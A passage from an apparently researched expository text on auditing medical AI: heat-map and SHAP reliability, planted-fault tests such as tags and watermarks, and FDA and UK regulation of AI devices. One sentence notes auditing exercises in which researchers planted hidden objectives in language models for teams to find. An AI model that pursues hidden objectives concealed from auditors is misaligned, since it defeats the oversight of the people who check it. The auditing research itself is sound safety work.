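The auditors used Grad-CAM, a common method for making heat maps. The maps suggested that the network concentrated on the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck. This edge forms part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve that radiologists check for breaks. The maps rarely highlighted the outer edge, even when it was clearly broken and the network had correctly found the fracture.

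This suggested a reason for the strange error. The outer edge of the displaced bone was plainly broken, but the pieces lay so that the inner edge still looked like an unbroken curve. A network that relied on the curve might have classified the hip as healthy. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues caution that little can be learned from a single error, and they don't report testing the idea. An auditor could test it by collecting other displaced fractures in which the curve looks intact and counting how many the network misses.

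The heat maps therefore suggested a plausible explanation for one of the ten errors and raised a general concern that the network was ignoring useful evidence. They did not reveal the threshold problem or the group with abnormal bones. The article reports no stress test like the marker swaps in the COVID-19 audit, so the explanation remained unconfirmed.

The error review also took much less work than the skin-lesion audit, since one radiologist had only ten mistakes to examine. But the team could identify the mistakes only because it knew the correct diagnoses. It had checked them against later scans and surgical records with at least six months of follow-up, and surgeons had operated on 91.4% of the fractures. The team had also developed the network itself, so Diakopoulos would call this an evaluation rather than an audit.

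Newer studies show that an expert reviewing a list of errors can also find a possible fix or learn that some errors may be less dangerous than they look. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* reports that a detector for children mistook normal growth plates, the soft zones where bones lengthen, for fractures. A developer could respond by training the detector on more images of healthy children. In *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, the system missed 38 cases of lung opacity but still flagged 25 of those X-rays as abnormal, so a radiologist would have been warned about them.

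The method also works for models that write text. In *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, a radiologist read 100 chest X-ray reports written by a vision-language model and found that some put an abnormality on the wrong side of the body. Because only one radiologist read them, the paper presents its list of failures as hypotheses. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review of studies on summarising medical records, found that only six of them (20%) included a failure analysis.

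### Faults that leave no errors to examine

Outcome data are most valuable when nobody can recognise a fault from single cases. *Augmentation or erosion* gives the example of a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not have worked out these rates, even with an explanation attached to each alert.

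Error analysis has the opposite weakness, since it starts from wrong outputs and can miss correct ones that a model produced for bad reasons. Liu and colleagues count such correct outputs as errors too, because they indicate a high risk of future mistakes. But the COVID-19 networks were nearly always right on held-out images, so a reviewer would have had few mistakes to examine. Heat maps and altered images have the clearest advantage here because an auditor can use them on correct outputs.

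Subgroup tests can expose such a shortcut without a heat map, but only if somebody thinks of the right group. Liu and colleagues describe a network that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a drain, which shows on the X-ray. Researchers who suspected the drains labelled them and found an AUC of 0.94 for patients who had one and 0.77 for those who did not. The network was therefore worse at detecting the condition in patients who still needed treatment.

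The hip-fracture audit could not check every suspicion of this kind, because the Adelaide data did not include the patients' race or the model of X-ray machine. The machine could matter, since Badgeley, Zech and colleagues had already reported in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019) that a network could use such background variables to predict hip fractures.

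Software can also search for groups that nobody has labelled. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tests methods that sort similar images into groups and compare the model's performance across them. The methods exposed performance gaps in both artificial and real medical data. A person still has to work out what the images in a group have in common, and the study describes the groups using whatever patient and image information is available. A heat map can also help find unlabelled groups by suggesting a feature for the auditor to label.

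Searching many groups produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 40 groups at the usual 5% significance level, about two will look suspicious even when the model works equally well for all of them. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) recommends correcting for the number of comparisons and reporting whether each group was large enough to reveal a real difference. In the paper's hospital data, a broad group of heart patients gave the clearest signal, while the results for smaller groups within it were less certain. An auditor who finds a suspicious group, whether through a heat map or a list of errors, therefore needs a fresh set of patients to confirm the finding.

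## Laboratory tests that plant a fault and see whether the tools find it

An auditor can confirm a suspected fault with new patients or altered images, but can't tell from a finished audit which faults the tools missed. Nobody knew in advance what was wrong with the COVID-19 networks or the skin-lesion classifiers, so the tools' findings couldn't be checked against a list of known faults. Published audits probably also make the tools look better than they are, because an audit that exposes a shortcut makes a better article than one that finds nothing.

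Researchers can test an explainability tool by planting a fault in a model. They train one model to rely on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, and a similar model to ignore it, then run the tool on both. Rahman and colleagues tested their skin-lesion audit in much the same way. This is the fairest test of an audit tool because the right answer is known in advance, so an explanation can't pass just by sounding plausible. The sound model matters as much as the faulty one, because a tool that flagged every model would catch every fault but couldn't tell faulty models from sound ones. Planted faults tend to be cruder than natural ones, however, so missing one is stronger evidence against a tool than finding one is evidence for it.

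### Heat maps of networks that had learned nothing

The first well-known tests checked whether heat maps depend on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, which destroys what the network has learned. If the heat map for a photograph of a bird looks the same afterwards, it can't have reflected what the network had learned about birds.

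A second check used networks trained on images whose labels had been shuffled. These networks memorised the labels of more than 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a heat map looks the same for one of these networks as for a properly trained one, it doesn't reflect any real link between images and labels.

The simple gradient map, which colours each pixel by its effect on the output, changed a great deal in both checks. So did Grad-CAM, the method from the hip-fracture audit. Guided backpropagation, a variant that drops negative signals on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the parameters became random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines the shapes in a picture without any model. With integrated gradients, which adds up each pixel's effect as the picture fades in from a blank one, the numbers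 changed because evidence for and against the answer got scrambled. But the outline of the bird remained visible, so someone judging the map by eye could have mistaken a ruined network for a working one.

A method that fails these checks is useless for finding faults in a model, but passing them shows only that the method's maps depend on the model in some way.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Four years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted faults in networks that read X-rays of hands and knees or recognised dog breeds (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). The hand network sorted children by bone age. For one version, the researchers pasted the tag "MGH" onto the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that the network would learn to recognise the tag. Other versions learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred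 background.

To check that the network had the fault, the team added the tag to images that the network had put in another class and counted how many switched to "pre-puberty". They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer than 10% switched for every class and each of the three signals.

They then tried three kinds of explainability tool. The first was heat maps, for which they tried four methods. The second was a concept method called TCAV, which measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user has defined in advance. The third ranks the training images by their influence on a given output.

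The team scored how similar two heat maps look. Unrelated pictures score close to 0, and the team treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Maps compared | Meaning of a high score | Gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged image, and an ideal map showing only the tag | The tool finds a fault that the auditor suspects | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.81 |
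| Faulty and sound networks' maps of untagged images | Nothing in the maps would alert an auditor who sees only untagged images | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Sound network's map of a tagged image, and the same ideal map | The tool raises a false alarm | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they did so almost as much when the network ignored it, so an auditor learns little from seeing the tag highlighted. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the checks in 2018, was the best at highlighting the tag but also produced the most false alarms, which makes sense for a method that mostly draws edges.

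Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the untagged images that the maps do not reveal an unknown fault. The scores of 0.35 to 0.39 support this less clearly than the researchers suggest, because by their own rule of thumb such maps are only weakly similar, so something had changed. Still, an auditor seldom has a fault-free version of the model to compare with, and a slightly different map of an untagged hand would not make anyone suspect a tag. None of the heat map methods detected the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

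TCAV detected the tag and the stripes if the researchers supplied them as concepts, but it did not detect the blur. It was less prone to false alarms. When the researchers gave it only ordinary clinical concepts, its results for faulty and sound networks were statistically indistinguishable.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of them had heard about possible false signals. The table shows the median answers for the faulty classifier.

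| Participants saw | No warning | Warned about possible false signals |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people less favorable toward the faulty classifier, but only the group given both TCAV and a warning judged it unfavorably overall. Among people given no warning, the influential training images also lowered the median rating of the fault-free classifier from 4 to 3, so they probably made people warier in general. The participants were volunteers judging dog-breed classifiers, and professional auditors with weeks to work might do better.

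### Suspected and unsuspected faults

If an auditor already suspects the tag, pasting it onto other images and counting how many outputs change is a better test than any of these tools. The researchers used this test to check that they had planted the fault.

An explainability tool would be most useful when nobody suspects a fault, which is where the tools did worst in 2022. But the comparison of untagged images is a harsher test than many audits, because it assumes that the auditor never sees the tag. Commonly, the suspicious feature appears in the images the auditor is looking at but nobody has thought about it yet, as with the markers and arrows in the COVID-19 X-rays. It would therefore help to run the tools on images from the sites that supplied the training data, where any tag is likely to appear.

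*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It proposes a score for fairly comparing all kinds of explanation when the fault is unknown, and argues only that some may be effective. The disagreement is partly about how to measure success. Later tests suggest that false alarms are the bigger problem.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A famous success for heat maps involves a network that told pictures of horses from pictures of cars. In 2019, researchers found that a heat map method called LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class, and they concluded that LRP had revealed the network's shortcut. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LRP would have highlighted the watermark even if it had not been a shortcut.

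In one experiment, researchers trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, so the watermark carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar photographs but fell to 0.79 on photographs where watermarks were equally common in both classes. A reviewer with these balanced photographs would have seen the fault in the test results.

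All five heat map methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the importance of an average part of the picture, whichever photographs the network had trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this score. Whether the network had learned to use the watermark, or had only seen it equally often on cats and dogs, explained 2% to 3%. Networks that had never seen a watermark in training gave it the most importance of all. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding of the same pictures, so that dark pixels had high values instead of bright ones, three of the five methods mostly gave the watermark less importance than its surroundings would suggest.

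The scores were consistently a little higher for the networks that used the shortcut, but an auditor could not have noticed this without a sound network for comparison. Clark and colleagues used everyday photographs and default settings, and did not test Grad-CAM or LIME, so the result may not extend to every tool. It still affects how to read the COVID-19 audit, because the left and right markers on an X-ray are bright letters with sharp edges, which such maps tend to highlight. Without the marker swaps, the heat maps would have been weak evidence that the networks used the markers.

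Some newer methods look for patterns across many heat maps rather than relying on one, which also reduces the number that experts must review by hand. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines heat maps with outlines of the objects in each picture. It reports that the resulting summaries reveal planted shortcuts even when these appear in only a small fraction of the images. This is encouraging, but judging the method also requires knowing how often the summaries point to an object that the network does not use.

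A test in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) shows how an auditor can overlook a fault that a tool has found. The researchers added static noise to electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and grouped the recordings by how similar their explanations were. The noisy recordings formed a clear cluster. The method is good at drawing attention to outliers, but this cluster was not an outlier because, at a contamination rate of 50%, relying on the noise was normal behaviour for the network. An auditor who looked only at the unusual cases would have missed it.

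*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) applies a similar idea to chest X-rays, tissue slides and skin lesions, among other images. It groups images by where the shortcut and the genuine evidence contribute to the output, and some small groups contain a large share of the model's errors. An auditor can use these groups even if the maps are imprecise, because the errors in each group can be counted without trusting the explanation.

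Some faults can't be seen by looking at the images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points out that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it. In earlier work, the same team compared the heat maps of networks that detect Alzheimer's disease on brain scans with those of networks that predict sex or race. The overlap suggested that the disease networks were using these characteristics. This method doesn't depend on a person seeing the fault, but someone must first think to test for sex or race and have labels for them.

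Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, asked whether a network's positive finding was more likely to be right when its heat map was concentrated on the chest. They planted no faults, but they knew the right diagnoses. They trained two networks on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Roughly half to two thirds of the positive findings were wrong, depending on the network and site.

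For the better of the two networks, 57% of the positive findings in Hanoi were false. Keeping only the half the network was most confident about lowered this to 42%. Keeping the half with the most chest-focused heat maps lowered it only to 50%, and at the NIH the same selection slightly raised the false share. Adding the heat map score to the network's confidence improved error detection by at most 0.011 in AUC for either network. Grad-CAM had passed the 2018 random-parameter check for both networks, so a map can depend on what a network has learned and still not help anyone decide whether to believe the network. An auditor wants to know about the model rather than one patient, but the result still counts against the habit of treating a map that lights up the lungs as reassuring.

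Researchers have run similar checks on tools for language models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a long list, which researchers hope people can name. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four reproduced the data fairly well. On real language models, versions with key parts fixed at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, had already found that such scores were often similar for trained and random language models.

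The method can still be useful for a specific question. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) describes two small models, only one of which had been trained on toxic comments. The top few features from a sparse autoencoder were enough for a judge to identify that model. The judge was another AI model standing in for a person, and it knew what kind of bias to look for. In larger exercises, researchers have planted hidden objectives in language models and had teams search for them.

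### Different tools, different answers

Auditors often run more than one tool, and the results often conflict. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. Chapagai and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed about which of one network's findings were based on the chest, while LIME agreed only weakly with either. For their other network, LIME and SHAP agreed, and Grad-CAM differed from both. So an auditor can't settle disagreements by identifying one tool as the unreliable one for every network.

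Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, show how this could mislead a regulator. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, and all three reached an AUC above 0.99. They then compared each network's heat maps from an early and a late stage of training, using only images that every network classified correctly at both stages. They scored the overlap between the highlighted areas from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

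| Network | Overlap measured with LayerCAM | Overlap measured with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 ranks first under Grad-CAM++, a closely related method. For COVID-19 images, the overlap between InceptionV3's maps from the two stages was 0.72 with LayerCAM and 0.40 with Grad-CAM++. The networks changed between the stages, so some of the shift in the maps may accurately reflect those changes, but the reversal in the ranking is harder to explain. A developer who wants a product approved may also have reason to make its explanations look good. Elangovan and Ting want regulatory submissions to name the exact attribution method, and want researchers to support any general claim of stability with several methods.

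Part of the instability comes from the data, and no better tool will remove it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. Suppose two blood tests both measure kidney function. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on the first test, and another run may produce an equally accurate model that relies mainly on the second. A ranking that stays the same for both models is therefore unfaithful to one of them. The solution is to give up completeness and report the two tests as tied, which an auditor would also want to know.

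### Explanations that fit some patients better than others

Average faithfulness can hide differences between groups of patients, just as average accuracy can. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a simple explanation model gives the same output as the complex model it imitates, and compared the results across groups.

The gaps varied widely. In data on whether law students pass the bar exam, LIME's agreement with a neural network was 21 percentage points lower for the worst-served racial group than on average. In data on deaths among 21,139 intensive-care patients, the corresponding gap between the worse-served sex and the average was under one point. The largest gap in the intensive-care data was 8.1 AUC points between men and women, when a small decision tree imitated a logistic regression model. The minority group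 did not always have the worst explanations. Special training for the explanation models narrowed some gaps but did not remove them.

SHAP's gaps were zero whenever it used all the features, because its contributions add up to the model's output for everyone by design. The zero gaps therefore don't show that SHAP divides the credit correctly among the features for either group. When the researchers limited SHAP to a few features, which makes explanations easier to read, gaps appeared.

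These gaps can mislead an audit for bias. Suppose a model labels 30% of men and 20% of women as high risk, while an explanation model labels 30% of men and 28% of women as high risk. An auditor who studied only the explanation model would see a difference of 2 points instead of 10. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the error in the apparent difference equals the difference between the explanation model's average errors for the two groups. The auditor can easily avoid this error here by counting the original model's outputs. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, add that equal attributions are not enough for fairness, because some groups may be less able to understand an explanation or act on it.

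### A question that SHAP cannot be relied on to answer

Auditors often want to know how a small change in one feature would affect a patient's score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than guessing at this.

Suppose a model bases its risk score on blood pressure alone. The average score is 0.10, and a patient with a pressure of 120 scores 0.30, so SHAP attributes 0.20 to blood pressure. That number doesn't show whether a slightly higher pressure would raise or lower the score. The model's curve could be rising or falling at 120, and we can adjust it at other pressures to keep the average at 0.10 either way, so SHAP gives 0.20 for both models.

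The theorem holds under these conditions:

1. The contributions add up to the difference between this patient's score and the average score for a set of reference cases. Also, if the model merely adds up separate effects, each feature's contribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both requirements.
2. The reference cases include some that lie outside the small range of changes the auditor is asking about.
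3. The model comes from a family flexible enough to behave in one way near this patient and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.
4. The auditor has only the attribution to go on, with no further knowledge about the data or how the model learned.

Then, for every rule that turns an attribution into a yes or no,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the behaviour that the rule catches, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the rule clears. Both are worst-case figures across all the models the family allows. Tossing a coin does just as well as the rule, since it gets 50% for each.

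The theorem covers only the worst case for SHAP, which may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested real networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Simple gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images. The image tests were severe because they evaluated single pixels, whereas an auditor would ask about a whole marker.

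Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again, many times if necessary. For ten pixels where a watermark might appear, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too steeply. Auditors can still use SHAP to pick which feature to test, but the theorem shows that a SHAP value of zero doesn't prove the feature has no effect on the model's output.

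### How much a flag should change a reviewer's mind

A tool with a high error rate can still provide some evidence. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10% of models of a certain kind rely on a shortcut, and that a tool flags 60% of those and 30% of the others. Among 1,000 models, the tool flags 60 of the 100 with a shortcut and 270 of the 900 without. Of the 330 flagged models, 60 rely on a shortcut, or about 18%. Of the 670 models the tool doesn't flag, 40 do, or about 6%.

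In terms of odds, the calculation is

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of faulty models flagged / share of sound models flagged)

Here the flag doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, which justifies further tests but hardly a refusal. The clean result is even weaker evidence, and a developer who presents it as proof of safety greatly overstates it.

| Faulty models flagged | Sound models flagged | Chance of a shortcut after a flag | After a clean result |
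|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 18% | 6% |
| 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 30% | 26% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 95% | 10% | 10% |

Fewer false alarms make a flag much more informative, and fewer misses do the same for a clean result. The last row roughly describes a tool that highlights every visible mark, as the heat maps in the watermark experiment did. Such a tool would find nearly all the planted faults, but its results would not help the reviewer tell whether a fault was present.

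A flag is more useful if it leads to a better test. Suppose the auditor swaps the suspicious feature in each of the 330 flagged models, and this test confirms 90% of the real shortcuts and wrongly confirms 5% of the rest. It would then confirm 54 real shortcuts and about 14 false ones, so about 80% of the confirmed shortcuts would be real. The 40 faulty models that the tool missed would not be tested. A second explainability tool would catch some of them only if it made different mistakes, so adding a second heat map method would not help if both methods respond to bright edges.

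To give such an analysis any weight, a regulator would therefore need to know what share of faulty models the tool catches when nobody has told the auditor what to look for, and what share of sound models it flags when their images contain the same tags and marks. Both rates should come from tests that use the exact method and settings in the submission and the same kind of medical data, with people reading the results as they would in a real audit. The similarity scores from 2022 and the importance scores from the watermark experiment don't provide these rates, because they compare maps rather than count verdicts on models.

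Tests should also report the catch rate for each type of fault, since a tool that finds every tag and no blur would look mediocre on average but be useless against blur. If differences between patients affect the explanations, the regulator needs the rates for each patient group. The number of test models also matters, because a tool that catches 18 faults out of 30 could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

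As with Da Silva's well-tested tool, the probability that a flagged model relies on a shortcut also depends on how common shortcuts are among models that have passed the other tests. If 1% of those models rely on shortcuts instead of 10%, a flag from the tool in the first row raises the probability from 1% to only about 2%.

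## What medical-device regulators ask for before a product is sold

In the United States, a company can get permission to sell an AI medical device without explaining any of its outputs, and many companies have. The FDA mainly asks how the developer built the model and how well the device works. The American market therefore shows how much performance evidence products have when they go on sale without a strong explainability requirement. British regulators have looked more closely at explanations, using a cancer-treatment tool as a test case.

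### Clearance by comparison

The vast majority of AI devices on the American market got there through the 510(k) route, in which the FDA compares a new device with one already on sale. The FDA may have cleared that device by comparing it with a still older one. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, warn that gaps in the evidence can pass down such a chain, because many of the older devices never had rigorous clinical tests either.

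The evidence regulators ask for also depends on what the device does. For triage software, which only moves suspicious scans to the front of a radiologist's queue, the main study measures the accuracy of the software alone. For software that helps a doctor read the scan, the main study is usually a reader study, which also tests the doctors. Neither kind of study shows why the model flags one scan and not another.

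### What the FDA wants to know about the model

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 describes in detail what the agency recommends a company submit, but a company may take another approach that meets the legal requirements. The guidance was still a draft when Taylor reported on it in October 2026, although the agency had moved it up from the second tier of an earlier priority list. The FDA's similarly named *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final, but it covers planned updates, which a company describes in advance and can then make without a new submission each time.

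Transparency is a major theme of the draft. The FDA defines it as communicating relevant information about a device's performance and design to people in a way they can understand and act on. The recommended label covers the model's inputs and outputs, the data behind it, its accuracy in important patient groups, and its known limitations. A company could supply all of this without explaining why the device gave a particular patient a high score.

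The FDA itself would receive much more. It wants a description detailed enough for "a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model", including the architecture, features, parameters and training method. A reviewer would have learned from such a description that the patient-risk algorithm predicted costs instead of illness, but not that the COVID-19 networks relied on the left and right markers, because they had picked that up in training without anyone designing them to.

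The FDA discusses explanations for users in a short passage in an appendix. It writes that explainability tools and visualizations can make a model more transparent and increase a user's confidence in its output. But it warns that they "could also significantly mislead users" if the company has not designed and validated them well for the people who will use them. Companies should therefore test any explanations they include, which means a company that leaves them out has less to test.

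The draft doesn't specify which tests would be appropriate. A usability study could show that doctors understand a heat map and act on it sensibly. But doctors may find an unfaithful map clear, so the company would also need a test with planted faults.

The FDA also notes that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. If a company learned from SHAP that its model relies on a scanner mark, mentioning the mark on the label probably would not solve the problem.

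Explainability tools can still influence a submission without appearing in it. The FDA recommends testing how foreseeable changes in input affect a model's performance, and notes that smartphone apps for skin lesions, for example, may be sensitive to changes in light. The colour-shift test from the skin-lesion audit would fit this recommendation well. The developer could submit the resulting error rates as ordinary performance evidence, whether or not altered images had suggested the test.

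But the developer should use the tools to look for shortcuts before the final test, on images set aside for that purpose. The FDA says that nobody should adjust a model based on its results on the final test data. Suppose a developer runs SHAP on the final test images, discovers that the model uses a scanner mark, and retrains it. Those images have now influenced the model, so they no longer give an independent measure of its accuracy, and the developer needs a new test set.

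### Explanations in products on sale

Between January 2016 and October 2023, the FDA cleared 104 different AI products that help doctors interpret medical images. According to the public summaries of these products, the most common arrangement was to offer no explanation at all. Where a product did offer one, it was usually a location, such as a box or a heat map over the suspicious area. Only a few offered anything else:

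| Type of explanation | Products |
|---|---|
| Description of the finding in words, such as "round" | 5 |
| Measurement, such as the size of a lesion | 5 |
| Similar examples from reference images | 1 |
| Altered image that would have changed the model's answer | 0 |

Even these numbers depend on a broad definition of explanation that includes information such as the size of a lesion. That information may be useful to a doctor even if the model did not use it.

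The main reason so many products offer nothing is that 59% of them were triage devices, which by definition do not mark the image. The radiologist still reads every scan, and the software affects only the order. The FDA has had to remind doctors that triage software for blocked brain arteries does not make a diagnosis and cannot rule out a blockage. Adding a heat map might lead some doctors to use the software for diagnosis anyway.

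The numbers also cover only what the doctor sees. A developer may have used heat maps during development and found several shortcuts the model had learned, but the summaries might not mention it. So the numbers show that companies can sell AI devices that don't give doctors explanations, but they don't measure how often explainability tools helped make those devices safer.

The summaries often leave out more basic information. Of the summaries for 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by the end of 2023, 47% did not report the study design, 53% the size of the training set, and 96% the patients' demographics. The FDA may have received these details in confidence, but a hospital that wants to know whether a product will work for its own patients has to ask the company for them. They would probably help the hospital more than a heat map would.

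### Three devices with evidence on patients' health

Da Silva and London defend opaque tools by pointing to evidence from trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trial evidence on every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025.

| Public evidence | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| FDA authorisation | 1,357 | 100% |
| Link to a registered clinical trial | 34 | 2.5% |
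| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial with patients' health as its main outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

A trial counted toward the last row only if it measured an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. Of the 34 trials, 28 measured accuracy or another indirect measure of health, and three measured the process of care. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

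More than three devices probably have outcome evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries and searched the medical literature for device and manufacturer names. They could easily have missed a trial that a hospital started after clearance, or a paper that did not name the product. But even if they missed nine out of ten devices with outcome evidence, only about 2% of all the devices would have it.

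They also point out that a lack of public evidence does not prove that the FDA's oversight is poor, because the agency receives information it does not publish. An earlier analysis they cite found that 6% of 950 AI devices had been recalled, and that nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance. These figures do not show how many of the recalls were related to shortcuts.

This seriously weakens the claim that performance evidence makes explanations unnecessary. Da Silva's imaginary tool and lithium both have strong evidence behind them, but most AI devices have no comparable published trial.

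A device's accuracy can sometimes be used as evidence that it improves health. If surgeons already know that repairing a broken hip helps the patient, a detector that finds more fractures will probably do some good, and requiring a trial to measure deaths would be wasteful. Relying on accuracy is much less safe for a score that predicts which patients will deteriorate, because the benefit depends on what doctors do with the prediction.

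Better explanations could not replace the missing trials either. Suppose software helps doctors find blood clots in the lungs. In 10,000 scans, they find 20 clots that they would otherwise have missed, but they also treat 100 patients who have no clot. The treatment saves 2 of the 20 patients with clots but causes serious bleeding in 3% of all 120, or three or four people. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the software would contain none of these numbers, because they depend on the drug, the patients and the doctors.

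Explanations are more useful for deciding how far the existing evidence applies. Three quarters of the 34 trials enrolled no more than 500 people, 23 took place only in the United States, and only nine reported results for any subgroup, so a reviewer often has to guess how a device will perform elsewhere. Explanations can inform that guess. If altering images suggests that a model is sensitive to lighting, the reviewer can ask for a test in a clinic with different lamps. The test is still needed to show how the device performs there.

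Critics of the current system mostly want more trials. In *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, co-author Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez calls clearance "the beginning of due diligence, not the end." The team proposes three stages of evidence. Before clearance, developers would test a device on existing data from diverse patients. Around the time of clearance, they would follow at least 500 patients in real clinics, and afterwards measure health outcomes in at least 2,000 patients at several hospitals. None of the stages, as AuntMinnie describes them, includes an explanation of the model, though an explainability audit would fit most naturally into the first.

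### Devices that write text

Generative AI makes both testing and explanation harder, because a device that writes free text can give a different answer to every question. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the American market in September 2026 used generative AI in a regulated way. In August, the FDA asked for the public's views in a discussion paper whose 26 questions extend to AI agents. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

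One of its main ideas is what the FDA calls a competency-based approach to evaluation before sale. The name suggests that companies would have to show what a device can do rather than how it works. *GenAI*, from the regulatory professionals' association RAPS, reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, whose advice differed widely. British regulators had already examined a product of this kind in some detail.

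### OncoFlow and its three explanations

The MHRA's AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox in which the regulator works through real products with their developers to learn where the rules cause difficulty. One product in the pilot was OncoFlow, which suggests treatments for cancer patients. One model extracts facts from the patient's records, then a second matches them to treatments using sources such as national guidelines and clinical trials. The software combines large language models with fixed rules.

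OncoFlow's developers provided a written statement, a display of reasoning steps and a SHAP chart. Participants in the MHRA's March 2025 workshop discussed what each was good for, though their views are not formal policy.

The explainability statement describes in plain language how the system uses patient data and guidelines to reach a suggestion. Participants thought current statements often include too little about how users will interpret the information. They suggested that an official template would make statements clearer and easier to compare. This would help regulators who review many products, but a statement is only the developer's description, so a reviewer can learn from it that OncoFlow consults a guideline but not how often the system misreads one.

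The reasoning display shows the steps from the patient's information to the recommendation. Participants expected it to take a lot of time at first and less as hospital teams got used to it. They considered it a useful starting point for routine and complex cases, as long as it shows which sources of information are missing. A record may not mention, for example, that a patient lives alone or would rather avoid a treatment with severe side effects. For regulatory purposes, participants thought the reasoning should match the device's intended use and safety controls, and that monitoring after sale was important for holding the manufacturer accountable.

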